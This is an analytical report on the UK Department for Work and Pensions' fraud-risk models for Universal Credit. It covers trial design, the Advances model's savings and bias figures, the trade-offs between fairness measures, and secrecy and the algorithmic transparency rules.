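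All three methods have to run at the same time and under the same conditions. Comparing the model's results in late 2026 with the 20% from 2024-25 would mix up the effect of the model with changes in the claims, the agents and the underlying error rate. One design would randomly divide a random sample of claims into three pools. The model would select claims from the first pool, the rules would select them from the second, and claims from the third would be picked at random. Agents would then review the same number from each pool without knowing how they were selected.

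The size of the pools also affects the hit rate. If the model picked a couple of thousand claims from all 7 million, it would take only those with the highest scores, and its hit rate might be very high. In full service the department would review about 13% of claims each year, which would take it much further down the ranking, so a small test of this kind would make the model look better than it would later be. Selecting 13% of a modest pool would give a fairer picture.

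The department should also choose and write down its main measure of success before the test starts. A useless model judged on five independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a fluke, would have a 23% chance of looking good on at least one.

The number of reviews depends on how small an improvement the department wants to be able to detect. For two hit rates p₁ and p₂, a standard formula for the number needed in each arm of the test is:

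n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a significant difference only 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the trial would detect a real difference of the chosen size four times out of five. The formula gives about 1,730 reviews in each arm for a rise from 21% to 25%, about 360 for a rise to 30%, and about 6,730 for a rise to 23%.

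These numbers are small for this programme. At the 2024-25 rate, agents complete about 3,700 reviews each working day, more than the 3,460 a two-arm test needs to detect a four-point rise. Even a "limited" test can easily be large enough, so the department would have no good excuse for an inconclusive result.

Testing whether the model works for a particular group takes many more cases. If the group makes up one claim in 20, each arm needs about 34,700 reviews to include 1,730 from that group. The department could reduce that number by sampling the group's claims at a higher rate. Measuring the money saved would also take more cases than measuring the hit rate, because a few very large overpayments can change the average substantially.

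Staff choose which of the model's suggested claims to review, so a good result could come from the model, the staff or both. To separate the two effects, the department could review a random sample of the claims that staff decided not to review. If those were wrong as often as the ones staff chose, the staff's selection would add little to the hit rate, although it might still spare some vulnerable people a review.

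### Guidance and audit on testing

Much of this is in the government's own guidance. The Cabinet Office's *Test, Learn and Grow Playbook* (2026), published a month before the trial became public, tells teams to write a test plan, measure success and use the evidence to decide whether to continue, change course, pause or stop. Dame Sarah Healey's promise to consider alternatives if the model underperforms is consistent with that guidance.

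The National Audit Office's report of 21 October 2026 on innovation at the department is broadly encouraging. The auditors looked at the department's appetite for risk, culture and approach to evaluation, and studied six examples of innovation. They conclude that the department is experimenting "in valuable ways", with signs of better customer service and productivity. The report mentions trials in jobcentres, as well as AI tools that help to write training materials for staff and to prevent interruptions in child maintenance.

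Those examples carry less risk than choosing whose benefit to check. If an AI tool writes a poor training manual, a colleague can correct it before anyone uses it, but a claimant whom a model wrongly selects has to go through the review. The auditors credit the department with treating innovations differently according to their risk, and say that innovation cannot compromise the department's duties to apply the law, protect sensitive data and provide reliable payments.

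They also want the department to build a culture where staff feel confident trying new things within clear boundaries. This matters for the trial because staff who are nervous about failure may be slow to report that a new model is no better than the old rules.

### The Advances model's results

Only the model for advances has a public record. The newest assessment of it is a letter on its effectiveness, which the Department for Work and Pensions (2026) sent to the Public Accounts Committee on 10 July and the committee published on 3 September. The letter may have superseded the best-known figures, which are older.

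According to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, the department found the model about three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than a random control group. Ministers have repeated the figure in Parliament. The comparison is a fair test of whether the model beats chance, since caseworkers check the claims without knowing whether they were selected by the model or at random.

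However, the ratio does not show how often the model is right, because "three times better" could mean a hit rate of 3% against 1%, or 60% against 20%. The department's estimate of advances fraud suggests that the rate is nearer the lower end. Schofield put this fraud at between nothing and £60 million in 2024-25, when the department paid £0.8 billion in advances, so at most about 7.5% of the money was lost to fraud. If the fraudulent share of requests is similar, a model three times better than chance would be right about 22% of the time at best, and more than three-quarters of the people it flagged would be making legitimate requests.

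The direct savings are small. Schofield told the committee that the model had saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that it flagged and caseworkers then rejected. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, calculates that this is at most about £1.6 million a year, and that the rejected requests are fewer than 0.2% of the total. By the department's figures, Targeted Case Review saves as much in a day and a half as the Advances model did in three years. This comparison somewhat overstates the reviews' advantage, because their savings include estimated future overpayments.

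It is not known whether the model has saved more than it cost. The department did not answer the question when Trendall's sister publication asked. A spokesperson repeated the threefold figure and spoke of being "on track to slash fraud rates in half by 2029". If that is a claim about the model, it is hard to take seriously, because Universal Credit fraud comes to more than £5 billion a year.

Schofield's defence was that the department's controls as a whole had prevented far more fraud than the model caught directly. He cited estimates of advances fraud, which fell from a range of £20 million to £85 million in 2021-22 to a range of up to £60 million in 2024-25. This is plausible, and a model that deters fraudsters would have fewer to catch. But the two ranges overlap so much that fraud could have been £40 million in both years. Even if fraud did fall, the figures cannot show how much was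 due to the model rather than to other checks or to fraudsters moving on to something else.

### Why "three times better" does not carry over

There are several reasons not to multiply the reviews' 21% by three and expect the selection model to be right 63% of the time.

The most basic difference is that the threefold figure compares the Advances model with chance, whereas the selection model has to improve on rules that already target riskier claims. If the rules were twice as good as chance, a model three times as good as chance would find only 50% more errors than the rules do.

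A large ratio is also easier to achieve when the problem is rare. If 2% of requests are fraudulent, a model can be three times better than chance even when 94% of the requests it flags are legitimate. If 24% of claims are wrong, 72% of the claims it flags would have to be wrong to reach the same ratio. The ratio could not exceed about four, because at that point every flagged claim would be wrong.

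The models are also meant to detect different things. The DWP says that reviews are not fraud investigations and "are not designed to detect attempts to deceive". A model that detects deception well might therefore be poor at detecting a pay rise that a claimant forgot to report, or a question about savings that they misunderstood.

Success for the Advances model also means that a caseworker rejects the request, whereas success for the selection model means that an agent finds the amount is wrong, even if only slightly. The Advances model's results don't indicate what the selection model's hit rate will be, but they do show that the department can build a model that beats chance and can run a control group.

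### Value for money and proportionality

The department's best argument for the trial is the scale of the reviews. At the 2024-25 volume, each extra percentage point on the hit rate would find about 9,200 more wrong claims a year, worth about £44 million by the department's own measure. That is more than 25 times the most the Advances model can have saved directly in an average year. A model only slightly better than the rules could therefore be excellent value if it cost little to build and run. The department would be failing in its duty to taxpayers if it never tried one.

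According to Beyond the Vote, MPs on the Public Accounts Committee asked the department in February 2026 to explain how it would spend the £3.5 billion of dedicated funding available from 2026-27, and how it would measure cost-effectiveness and return on investment.

Critics ask whether the results justify what a model does to people. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall's sister publication that the small savings from the Advances model raised questions "about the proportionality of that tool", since the DWP had justified it partly by the size of the fraud and partly by the model's effectiveness. In its fairness assessment of July 2025, the DWP called the model "reasonable and proportionate" as a fraud control and saw minimal concerns of discrimination or harm to legitimate claimants, although it also planned to retrain the model.

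Selman is more convincing about size. A fraud wave of £98 million to £147 million explains why the department wanted new controls in 2020, but it cannot justify a model that directly saves at most £1.6 million a year. The department could reply that the harm is also small, since flagged people with legitimate requests typically wait one more day for their money. That is reasonable for most of them, but less so for someone who has nothing left to live on.

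The selection model could save much more money, and it could also do more harm, because a review takes weeks and can be distressing, as the interviews by Bennett and colleagues help to show. But the department would review hundreds of thousands of claims a year with or without the model. The model changes who faces a review, and perhaps how many people do. If it finds more errors per review than the rules do, it could reduce the burden on people whose claims are correct, which would give critics of the reviews a reason to welcome it. If it only matches the rules, claimants would face a less transparent selection method with no benefit to them.

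## How bias is tested for and what the tests found

A model that finds more wrong payments per review could still direct most of its needless reviews at one group of claimants. The department has not published a test of the selection model for this. Its published test of the Advances model, covering 2024-25, is probably the best public evidence on how any of its models treats different groups.

### How bias gets into a model

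A model can flag non-UK nationals more often even if its developers leave out nationality, because it may use other facts that correlate with nationality, which statisticians call proxies. For example, a model with no information about nationality might flag 10% of people with less than two years of UK address history and 2% of everyone else. If 20% of UK nationals and 60% of non-UK nationals have a short history, the model will flag 3.6% of UK nationals and 6.8% of non-UK nationals, which is almost twice the rate.

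Dropping the address history might not help much, since the age of a bank account or a gap in tax records would carry some of the same information. A proxy can also be a real sign of fraud, since someone using an invented identity will have a short address history too. DWP points out that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, so a fraudulent request may look like legitimate ones from a particular group. If criminals often pose as new arrivals, the model will flag real new arrivals along with them.

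Skewed past checks are another source of bias. If caseworkers used to refuse people whose foreign documents they could not verify, the training data will record those requests as fraudulent.

The data can also contain few cases from some groups. Several adults at one address may suggest an undeclared partner in most households, but be ordinary in a community where grandparents live with the family. If that community accounts for 1% of past cases, learning the exception improves the model's overall accuracy very little.

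### Relative likelihood and the department's two measures

DWP compares groups by their relative likelihood, which is one group's rate divided by the comparison group's rate. If a model flags 6% of one group and 4% of the comparison group, the relative likelihood is 1.5. DWP uses the group with the most requests as the comparison group because this makes the estimates more robust, but says this group is not necessarily an ideal.

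The bias test compares groups on two measures. Risking disparity compares how often the model flags each group as high-risk. Outcome disparity compares how often staff confirm those flags. For an advance, confirming the flag means refusing the payment.

The department then uses 95% confidence intervals to test whether chance could explain the difference, and considers whether the difference is large enough to matter. It calls a disparity "notable" if it falls below 0.80 or above 1.25. This is the four-fifths rule, which the department also uses in its statistics on benefit sanctions. The upper limit is 1 divided by 0.80, so swapping the two groups does not change the result. But these limits are a convention, and a disparity of 1.24 that affects a very large group could do more harm than one of 1.30 that affects a few hundred people.

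The department treats it as a good sign when both disparities point the same way. It reasons that a model should flag a group more often if fraudulent requests are more common in that group. That is sensible, but the direction of the two figures is a poor test of whether the model does this. If fraud is twice as common in one group and the model is equally accurate for both, it will flag the first group twice as often and staff will confirm the same share of flags in each, so the outcome disparity will be 1.0.

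An outcome disparity well below 1 suggests that the model flags a group too readily, whether the risking disparity is high or low. One well above 1 suggests that it flags the group too rarely. The outcome disparity is only a guide, because an average can hide what happens to requests just over the threshold.

### Why fairness measures conflict

In this invented example, staff confirm 30% of flags in both groups.

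| | UK nationals | Non-UK nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 5,000 (5%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Flags that staff confirm | 1,500 | 300 |
| Flagged without cause | 3,500 | 700 |
| Flagged without cause, as a share of requests | 3.5% | 7% |

The outcome disparity is 1.0, so a flag is equally good evidence of fraud for UK and non-UK nationals. But non-UK nationals are twice as likely to be checked unnecessarily. Whether the model counts as biased therefore depends on which of these measures is used.

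The department could narrow the gap by flagging only the riskiest 5% of requests from non-UK nationals. If staff confirmed 40% of those 500 flags, the share of non-UK nationals flagged without cause would fall to 3%, slightly below the figure for UK nationals. However, the model would miss 100 fraudulent requests that it used to catch, and the outcome disparity would rise to 1.33, which the department would call notable. The score needed to flag a non-UK national would also be higher than for a UK national, so the model would treat people differently because of their nationality.

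Better engineering can reduce this conflict but cannot normally remove it. For any group, let p be the share of requests that are fraudulent, t the share of fraudulent requests that the model flags, and c the share of flags that are correct. The share of honest requests that the model flags is then:

f = [p / (1 − p)] × t × (1 − c) / c

If t and c are the same for two groups but p is different, f must differ too, unless the model never flags an honest request. If fraud in the example accounted for 2% of requests from UK nationals and 4% of those from non-UK nationals, the model would catch 75% of the fraud in each group but flag 3.6% of honest requests from UK nationals and 7.3% of those from non-UK nationals.

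The numbers in the table could also come from a biased model. If fraud is equally common in both groups, at 3% of requests, the model catches all 300 fraudulent requests from non-UK nationals but only half of the 3,000 from UK nationals. Both explanations produce the same risking and outcome disparities, so these measures cannot distinguish between them.

To find out, DWP would need to know how much fraud the model misses in each group. The low-risk requests in its control group provide some evidence on this, but DWP does not break down the results by group. A single year may have too few confirmed frauds among those requests for a reliable breakdown, but DWP could combine several years.

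### The analysis of February 2024

Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes the department's earlier analysis of the Advances model, completed in February 2024 and later released, with redactions, to the Public Law Project. The department found statistically significant disparities in both referrals and outcomes for age, disability, marital status and nationality. The redactions hid which groups the model flagged more, so readers could not tell, for example, whether it was more or less likely to pick out disabled people wrongly.

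The department concluded that the disparities raised no "immediate concerns of discrimination or unfair treatment", mainly because a person makes every decision. It applied the same reasoning to race, sex, sexual orientation and religion, which it had not analysed, because its safeguards cover everyone. This argument is weak because, although a careful caseworker can prevent a wrongful refusal, by the time the caseworker sees the request the claimant already faces a check that others have avoided.

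The department said some disparity was to be expected for people aged 25 and over and for disabled people, because both groups are linked to higher Universal Credit payments. The larger sums at stake might explain why these groups' requests were worth checking, but they do not show that the requests were more likely to be fraudulent.

Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project accused the department of a "hurt first, fix later" approach. Computer Weekly noted that the analysis did not discuss automation bias. This omission is less serious for advances because caseworkers do not see the model's rating.

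The department has probably produced many more analyses than it has released. UKAuthority reported that the department was checking fairness weekly during the model's early period, and the 2024 document promised further assessments every quarter.

### The results for 2024-25

The July 2025 assessment finally gave figures. DWP looked at the requests that the model scored between April 2024 and March 2025. If a claimant had made several, it picked one at random so that nobody counted more than once. The table combines the results from DWP's statistical annex.

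| Group | Compared with | Risking disparity | Outcome disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
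| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Every difference is statistically significant except the outcome disparity for non-UK nationals.

The clearest problem is with older claimants. The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and staff confirmed flags on the older group little more than half as often, so the gap in needless checks must be even wider than the gap in flags. The poor results start at 45. Trendall describes the problem as affecting claimants aged 35 and upwards, but the department used the 35-to-44 group for comparison. People over 50 account for most of the recent growth in Universal Credit, so the problem affects a growing part of the caseload.

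DWP advises caution about the figure of 49.24 for people aged 66 and over because the sample is so small. They made up 0.1% of the requests analysed. People this age can claim Universal Credit only if they have a younger partner or moved from tax credits, and the model may have learned to flag them because they are unusual on a working-age benefit. If so, this was a poor reason to flag them, because staff confirmed flags on this group less than a quarter as often as flags on people aged 35 to 44.

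The department has withheld how often the model flags people in the other age groups, but that extreme ratio puts an upper limit on those rates. The model cannot have flagged more than 100% of the oldest group, so it flagged at most about 2% of people aged 35 to 44 (100 divided by 49.24). The corresponding limit for people aged 55 to 65 is 5.7%. A large relative disparity can mean a fairly small difference in risk for each person, but with 1.4 million advances paid a year, it may still affect thousands.

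The result for nationality resembles the invented example. The model flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, and staff confirmed about the same share of flags in both groups. Non-UK nationals were therefore also more than twice as likely to face a needless check. The department calls the two confirmation rates equivalent in its results, and the figures support this, but its final assessment refers to a "reduced likelihood" of correct referrals for non-UK nationals.

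For couples, the department reported a "good" outcome because both figures are below 1. That is hard to accept, because an outcome disparity of 0.24 suggests that the model should flag far fewer couples. If staff confirmed 20% of flags on single claimants, for example, they confirmed only about 5% of flags on couples. Couples would then have faced roughly as many needless checks per request as single people, while the model found very little fraud among them.

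The figures for people who reported an illness are more reassuring, since the model flagged them about a third as often as other people. But its flags on them were correct less often than its flags on others, so it could perhaps flag even fewer of them.

Despite these results, DWP saw only "minimal concerns" and kept the model in use, partly because the median delay for legitimate requests was only one day. But a median doesn't reflect how long the slowest cases took, and the department did not publish it by group. If foreign documents take longer to check, for example, non-UK nationals could face longer delays as well as more frequent ones. DWP admitted that the model was not working as well as expected for some age groups and promised to retrain it.

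### Whether retraining followed

DWP's December 2025 transparency record sets no deadline for retraining and refers readers to the July 2025 assessment for the evidence on fairness. In April 2026, Trendall reported that an "effectiveness assessment", due later that year, would give details of the retraining and the changes made.

The Department for Work and Pensions sent MPs a letter about that assessment in July. The department had also promised a new fairness analysis after the retraining, but does not appear to have published a second statistical annex like the one from 2025. The figures for 2024-25 may therefore describe a version of the model that is no longer in use.

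A new analysis would have to cover every group, including those with good results the first time. If caseworkers check the same number of requests as before and the retrained model flags fewer people aged 55 to 65, it must flag more people from other groups. Retraining could therefore create a disparity for another group even if it made the model more accurate overall.

### What the department could not test

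The department tested only one protected characteristic in 2025: age, which it knows from claimants' dates of birth. For characteristics such as ethnicity and religion, it relies on optional questions in the Universal Credit claim, and it analyses the answers only if at least 70% of people have given an answer other than "prefer not to say". Fewer than 70% of the people the model flagged had done so.

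Such a threshold is reasonable, because missing answers can badly distort a comparison. Suppose two ethnic groups have 10,000 claimants each and the model flags 500 in each, so the true risking disparity is 1.0. Among claimants who are not flagged, 80% of each group answer the ethnicity question. Among those who are flagged, 80% of the first group answer it but only 40% of the second. The department would see 400 flags among 8,000 people in the first group and 200 among 7,800 in the second. The measured disparity would be 0.51, and the model would seem to favour the second group even though it flags both at the same rate.

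Withholding a misleading figure is better than publishing it, but it leaves the question of bias unanswered. According to Trendall, Amnesty International told the Public Accounts Committee that the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". Amnesty also accused the department of using this limitation to excuse itself from its legal duty to ensure equal treatment.

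DWP does not seem to have answered Amnesty directly. When asked about the model's savings, a spokesperson said "real people always make the final call" and that safeguards protect genuine claimants. In its assessment, DWP says it found no direct proxies for the missing characteristics and that its safeguards apply regardless of a claimant's characteristics.

Amnesty is right that safeguards cannot replace a test, but "untestable" goes too far because the department could collect better data. It could ask a random sample of flagged and unflagged claimants about their ethnicity, sex and religion, explain why it was asking, and follow up with those who did not reply. Good data on a few thousand claimants would be more useful than patchy data on a million. Some people would understandably refuse to give a benefits department more personal information, so an independent research body might get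 more replies.

Race is a protected characteristic under the Equality Act, and section 9 defines race to include nationality. The nationality disparity of 2.27 is therefore more relevant to equality law than DWP implies when it says that the Act refers to nationality but does not make it a protected characteristic. The disparity does not prove unlawful discrimination, since the Act allows a practice that puts one group at a disadvantage if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Preventing fraud is clearly a legitimate aim, so any legal dispute would probably be about proportionality.

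The category "non-UK nationals" is also very broad, and an average for the whole category would not show differences between nationalities. For example, the model could flag Irish citizens about as often as UK nationals, but flag people from a few other countries five times as often.

The department reported results for disability and marital status in 2024, but in 2025 it cautioned, correctly, that a reported illness may not amount to a disability and that couples who claim together may not be married. Big Brother Watch nevertheless says that reported illness, joint claims and nationality serve as proxies for disability, marital status and ethnicity. They are poor proxies, but a large disparity in one of them is still a reason to look for better data.

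The department also could not study combinations of protected characteristics. An apparent disparity by age might be due to something else that is more common among older applicants, or the model might treat older women differently from older men.

### Staff decisions as the measure of truth

Outcome disparity has another weakness. The department counts a flag as correct whenever a caseworker refuses the advance, but caseworkers can be wrong, and may be wrong more often about some groups than others.

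For instance, the model might flag 1,000 requests from UK nationals, of which 200 are fraudulent, and 1,000 from non-UK nationals, of which 150 are. Caseworkers identify all the fraud but also refuse 50 honest non-UK nationals whose papers they find confusing. They have refused 200 people in each group, so the outcome disparity is 1.0. The caseworkers' mistakes hide the fact that the model's flags were right only three-quarters as often for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals.

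Keeping the model's rating from caseworkers does not solve this problem, because they can still see who the claimant is. A better check would have a second team decide a sample of the same requests again, with names and nationalities removed where possible. If the second team agreed with the refusals equally often for both groups, the published outcome disparity would be much more convincing.

### The inquiry by the citizens' rights monitor

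The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which monitors the post-Brexit rights of European citizens in the UK, looked into the Advances model after hearing concerns about discrimination by nationality. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 6 August 2026) announced that the IMA would take no further action. Its staff had visited the department and seen classified information, which assured them that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model".

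This evidence is useful because an outside body saw material that the public cannot see. It rules out the crudest form of bias, in which the model adds points for being foreign. It may also rule out some obvious proxies, because the monitor included the words "or similar", but the monitor does not define that phrase.

It does not contradict the disparity of 2.27, because a model can flag non-UK nationals more than twice as often with no information about their nationality, as the example of address histories shows. The IMA went further and said it was assured that European citizens with rights under the Brexit agreements were not at "any increased risk of experiencing disadvantage". That is harder to reconcile with the department's figures. The model may flag these citizens less than other non-UK nationals, or the IMA may not regard a one-day delay as a disadvantage. The published decision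 does not include figures that would settle this.

The monitor also protects only citizens of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway with rights under the agreements, so its decision offers no assurance to someone from India or Nigeria. It drew its published evidence on fairness from the July 2025 assessment, the department's transparency record, and reports by the National Audit Office and the data protection regulator. Its inquiry was about advances and did not cover the selection model.

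### What carries over to the selection model

When the trial became public, researchers including Mark Bennett warned that the selection model might disadvantage some claimants. The results for advances make that concern reasonable, because they show that a model the department had developed, tested and monitored for years could still flag some groups too readily. According to Big Brother Watch, the department's analyses of several pilot tools also found disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and reported illness. Those pilots may resemble the selection model more than the Advances model does, but the group's summary gives no figures for them.

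Sweden and Denmark have had similar problems. Computer Weekly mentions a 2024 investigation by Lighthouse Reports and Svenska Dagbladet, which found that Sweden's system disproportionately targeted marginalised groups for fraud investigations. Also in 2024, Amnesty reported that Denmark's automated welfare system made it harder for disabled people, migrants and people on low incomes to get benefits. Campaigners and journalists tend to investigate systems they already suspect, so these cases do not show how common the problem is.

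None of this shows which groups the selection model would disadvantage, because it works on established claims and probably has different information about them. The Advances model rarely flagged people who reported an illness, but the selection model might flag them often, because a long illness can make a claim more complicated and harder to keep up to date. Reviews also cover honest mistakes. People who struggle with forms or with English may make more of them, so even an accurate model could concentrate reviews on claimants who find a review especially hard.

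A disparity of the same size would also do more harm in reviews than in advances, because a review burdens a claimant more than a day's wait for an advance. The department currently reviews about 13% of claims a year and finds nothing wrong in four-fifths of those reviews. If it selected one group at that rate and another at twice that rate, and still found nothing wrong in four-fifths of reviews in each group, about one in ten claimants in the first group and one in five in the second would go through a needless review each year.

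The selection model might be easier to test than the Advances model. The 70% threshold was a problem among people the Advances model had flagged, but established claimants may have answered the equality questions more often. Agents also speak to people during reviews and could invite them to fill in any missing answers after the result is settled, when the answers could not affect it.

The department would need about 1,100 reviews of selected claims in each group to detect a difference between hit rates of 25% and 20%, an outcome disparity of 0.8. Even if a group made up only one in 20 selected claims, agents would complete enough reviews in about six working days at the 2024-25 rate. Measuring risking disparity requires no reviews, because the department could run the model on every Universal Credit claim and compare the scores by age and nationality. This would show how unevenly the model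 would select people before the department sent anyone a journal message.

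## What is kept secret and who can check

Before anyone faces a review, the department could check how unevenly the model selects people, but no rule clearly requires it to publish what it finds. It has released no results from the trial and says the criteria will stay confidential. Some of this secrecy probably protects public money, but the department is also withholding facts that would be of little use to a fraudster.

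### The case for confidentiality

The department's reasons for secrecy are best known from the Advances model. According to Trendall, it believes the details it withholds could help people defraud it. The argument is that published criteria would show fraudsters what triggers a check, so they would change their claims to avoid one and the public would lose money.

Publishing the exact criteria would show what triggers a check. Suppose a model gives a self-employed claimant a score of 0.77 after 20 months without a reported change, and the cut-off is 0.5. If reporting a new phone number resets the count and lowers the score to 0.31, anyone who knows the formula can easily avoid a review. A list of features without the weights would be less useful to a fraudster, who might still guess which ones to change. A statement that the model uses "earnings, household and payment history" would reveal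 almost nothing, because those facts already determine most Universal Credit awards.

Some fraudsters would adapt, as the advice people shared on social media in 2019 shows. The Advances model is particularly exposed because the DWP lets people make another request after a refusal, so a fraudster can change a detail and try again. The selection model would be harder to probe, because claimants become eligible for review only after six months and the department also picks some claims at random. A fraudster who escaped review would not know whether a false detail had worked.

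Amnesty International rejects the argument about adaptation, saying in Computer Weekly's *DWP accused of shielding AI deployments from public scrutiny* that these systems often rely on characteristics such as race or disability, which nobody can change in order to cheat. This reply is weak for advances, because the only protected characteristic the Advances model uses is age, and someone who invents an identity can choose an age. Currie and Spring quote a 2023 audit report which says fraudsters are more likely to claim to be over 25, because that brings a higher payment. Amnesty's point is stronger for reviews, since the department has presumably verified most claimants' identities by then, but people can still lie about their savings or who lives with them.

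People who have made an honest mistake have no reason to evade a check, and might correct their claims if they knew what often goes wrong. The department already tells the public that earnings, partners and savings account for most of the money lost to fraud, so it evidently does not treat the broad areas of risk as secret.

The selection model may be harder to game than the Advances model, but far more money depends on it, so the department has a stronger financial reason to keep its weights and cut-off secret.

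### Facts that would not help a fraudster

The argument for secrecy is much weaker for facts about how widely the department uses a model and how well it works.

| Information | Use to a fraudster | Advances model | Selection model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact features, weights and cut-off | High | Withheld | Withheld |
| Broad types of data | Low | "Claim characteristics" | Not published |
| Existence and purpose | Very low | Published | Disclosed in November 2026 |
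| Number of claims flagged | Very low | Withheld | Not published |
| Hit rate | Very low | Published only as a ratio to chance | Not published |
| Fairness results | Low | Partly published | Not published |

The department has published the number of claims checked and the hit rate for Targeted Case Review as a whole. A fraudster could estimate the odds of a review from those figures, so a separate count for the selection model would add little. The department also publishes every year how much fraud it fails to prevent, which arguably encourages fraudsters more than any hit rate would.

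Fairness results are slightly more sensitive. A fraudster who learned that the Advances model flags people less often if they report an illness might invent one. The department still published that comparison but withheld the underlying rates. The same compromise could work for the selection model.

The best objection to releasing individually harmless facts is probably the "mosaic effect", in which someone combines several of them into something harmful. Currie and Spring discuss this risk, and call their own assembly of released documents a "good faith mosaic". The risk is real for technical details, because a list of data sources and a full set of results by group might together reveal some of the model's features. A hit rate seems unlikely to help a fraudster, even when combined with other facts.

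The government's guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), warns that too much detail could let someone avoid triggering a fraud warning. It advises departments to limit what they say about technical design and data in such cases, but notes that they may still be able to describe how staff use the tool in making decisions.

### How facts about the Advances model came out

Most of what the public knows about the Advances model came out slowly, and often because someone challenged a refusal. Currie and Spring studied 51 freedom of information requests, all made through the website WhatDoTheyKnow since 2018. The department fully answered seven, partly answered 24 and refused 16. It said it did not hold the information requested in the other four.

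Most refusals relied on section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which exempts information if releasing it would be likely to prejudice law enforcement, including the prevention or detection of crime. A public body can use this exemption only if the public interest in withholding the information outweighs the public interest in releasing it.

The outcome of a request often depended on the requester's persistence. Two people who asked for the data protection assessment of the Advances model got nothing, while two others obtained it after complaining to the ICO, which enforces freedom of information law. One of the successful requests took from July 2022 to September 2023. If a request about the selection model took as long, the live test could end before the answer arrived.

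The department released the same assessment three times, and the last version had far fewer passages blacked out. Either the risk of releasing those passages had passed or the department had initially redacted more than necessary.

The department was also inconsistent about releasing its fairness analysis. It completed the analysis in February 2024, refused two requests for it, then released a redacted copy to another requester that August. The findings became widely known in December, when the Guardian reported on the document, which the Public Law Project had obtained. Big Brother Watch obtained more internal documents, including analyses of several pilot models. It told Computer Weekly that the department uses the threat of fraud as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" to operate in secret.

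The DWP published its first fairness figures in July 2025, more than three years after the model went live. In December it published a transparency record under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), but withheld 17 fields under section 31. Some of these are easy to justify, such as the model's architecture and the description of its training data. It is puzzling that the DWP also withheld the model's name and version, and how often it uses the model, even though it disclosed in the same record that it paid 1.4 million advances in a year.

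Even some completed fields contain little information. The field for risks and mitigations lists none and only repeats the overall conclusion of the fairness assessment that the record links to.

Much of what came out was unremarkable, and this history doesn't show that the department was hiding a scandal. The department used a random control group and hid the scores from caseworkers, both of which reflect well on it. If it had published earlier, it could have taken credit for those safeguards.

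### Whether the trial needs a transparency record

The government's rules appear to require an ATRS record for the selection model during the trial. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) names the DWP among the first departments it covers. It applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, and these can include tools with "a triaging or scoring function". The duty begins at the "Beta/Pilot" phase, which would ordinarily include a live test on real claims.

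The department would find it difficult to argue that the model has no significant influence just because staff choose the claims. The policy covers tools that merely assist a decision, and a model with no influence on selection would not be worth testing.

The general ATRS guidance is less clear. It says in one place that departments should publish records while piloting a tool, and in another that only records for tools in production will appear in the public repository. But the guidance describes the exemptions policy, which sets out the mandatory rule, as still in development, so the passage seems to be older than the policy.

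A third official page, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, weakens the deadline because it says departments must publish a record "or show how you plan to publish" one. The DWP might therefore meet that commitment by showing that it plans to publish a record after the test ends.

The DWP could publish a record of the selection model and still keep the criteria secret by removing the sensitive fields. Under the scope and exemptions policy, a department can withhold an entire record only in rare cases, such as when it could not confirm that the tool exists, and the DWP has already confirmed that this model exists. Most teams need an estimated three to five hours to write a record once they have the information, according to the guidance.

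It is unclear whether the DWP has published a record for the selection model. In April 2026 Trendall counted 125 public sector records, including 12 from the DWP. Of the 125, 116 had appeared since the start of 2025, so compliance has improved.

Enforcement of the standard is weak. In a written answer of February 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), the technology minister Ian Murray said it is "a policy mandate rather than a legislative requirement". The government enforces it partly through spending controls, which require a team to commit to publishing a record before it receives money for a tool. That commitment does not guarantee a useful record, and a model that the department's own staff build within an existing budget might not need a separate request for funds.

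Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that departments risk "marking their own homework" on exemptions. The ATRS exemptions are based on those in freedom of information law, but someone who disagrees with a redaction in an ATRS record doesn't have the right to complain that they would have under that law.

A member of the public could partly get round this by making a freedom of information request for the full internal version of the record, and complaining to the ICO if the department refused. The policy tells departments to imagine that someone has made such a request. A real one would bring the redactions within an enforceable system, although the experience with the Advances model suggests it could take a year or more.

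### No central list of models

Nobody outside the department can easily tell whether a record is missing, because the government has no complete list of the tools in use. Murray said in his February answer that there was "no single mandated reporting mechanism" to count them all. Asked in another question about a register of AI systems, he referred to the ATRS, according to Parallel Parliament. In November 2026, answering written question 44419, the government again acknowledged that it does not centrally track the AI models departments use.

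The ATRS cannot fill this gap, because each organisation decides which of its tools to include. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), a post on the official Data in Government blog, explains that the ATRS team asked each organisation to map the algorithmic tools that fall within the rules. A department that overlooks a model will leave it out of both its internal map and the public repository.

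The National Audit Office had to survey government bodies to get an overall picture of their AI use. *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) reports that 37% of the bodies that responded said they had deployed AI, and another 37% were piloting or planning it. A survey like this measures how common AI is, but it does not give claimants or MPs a list of models to ask about.

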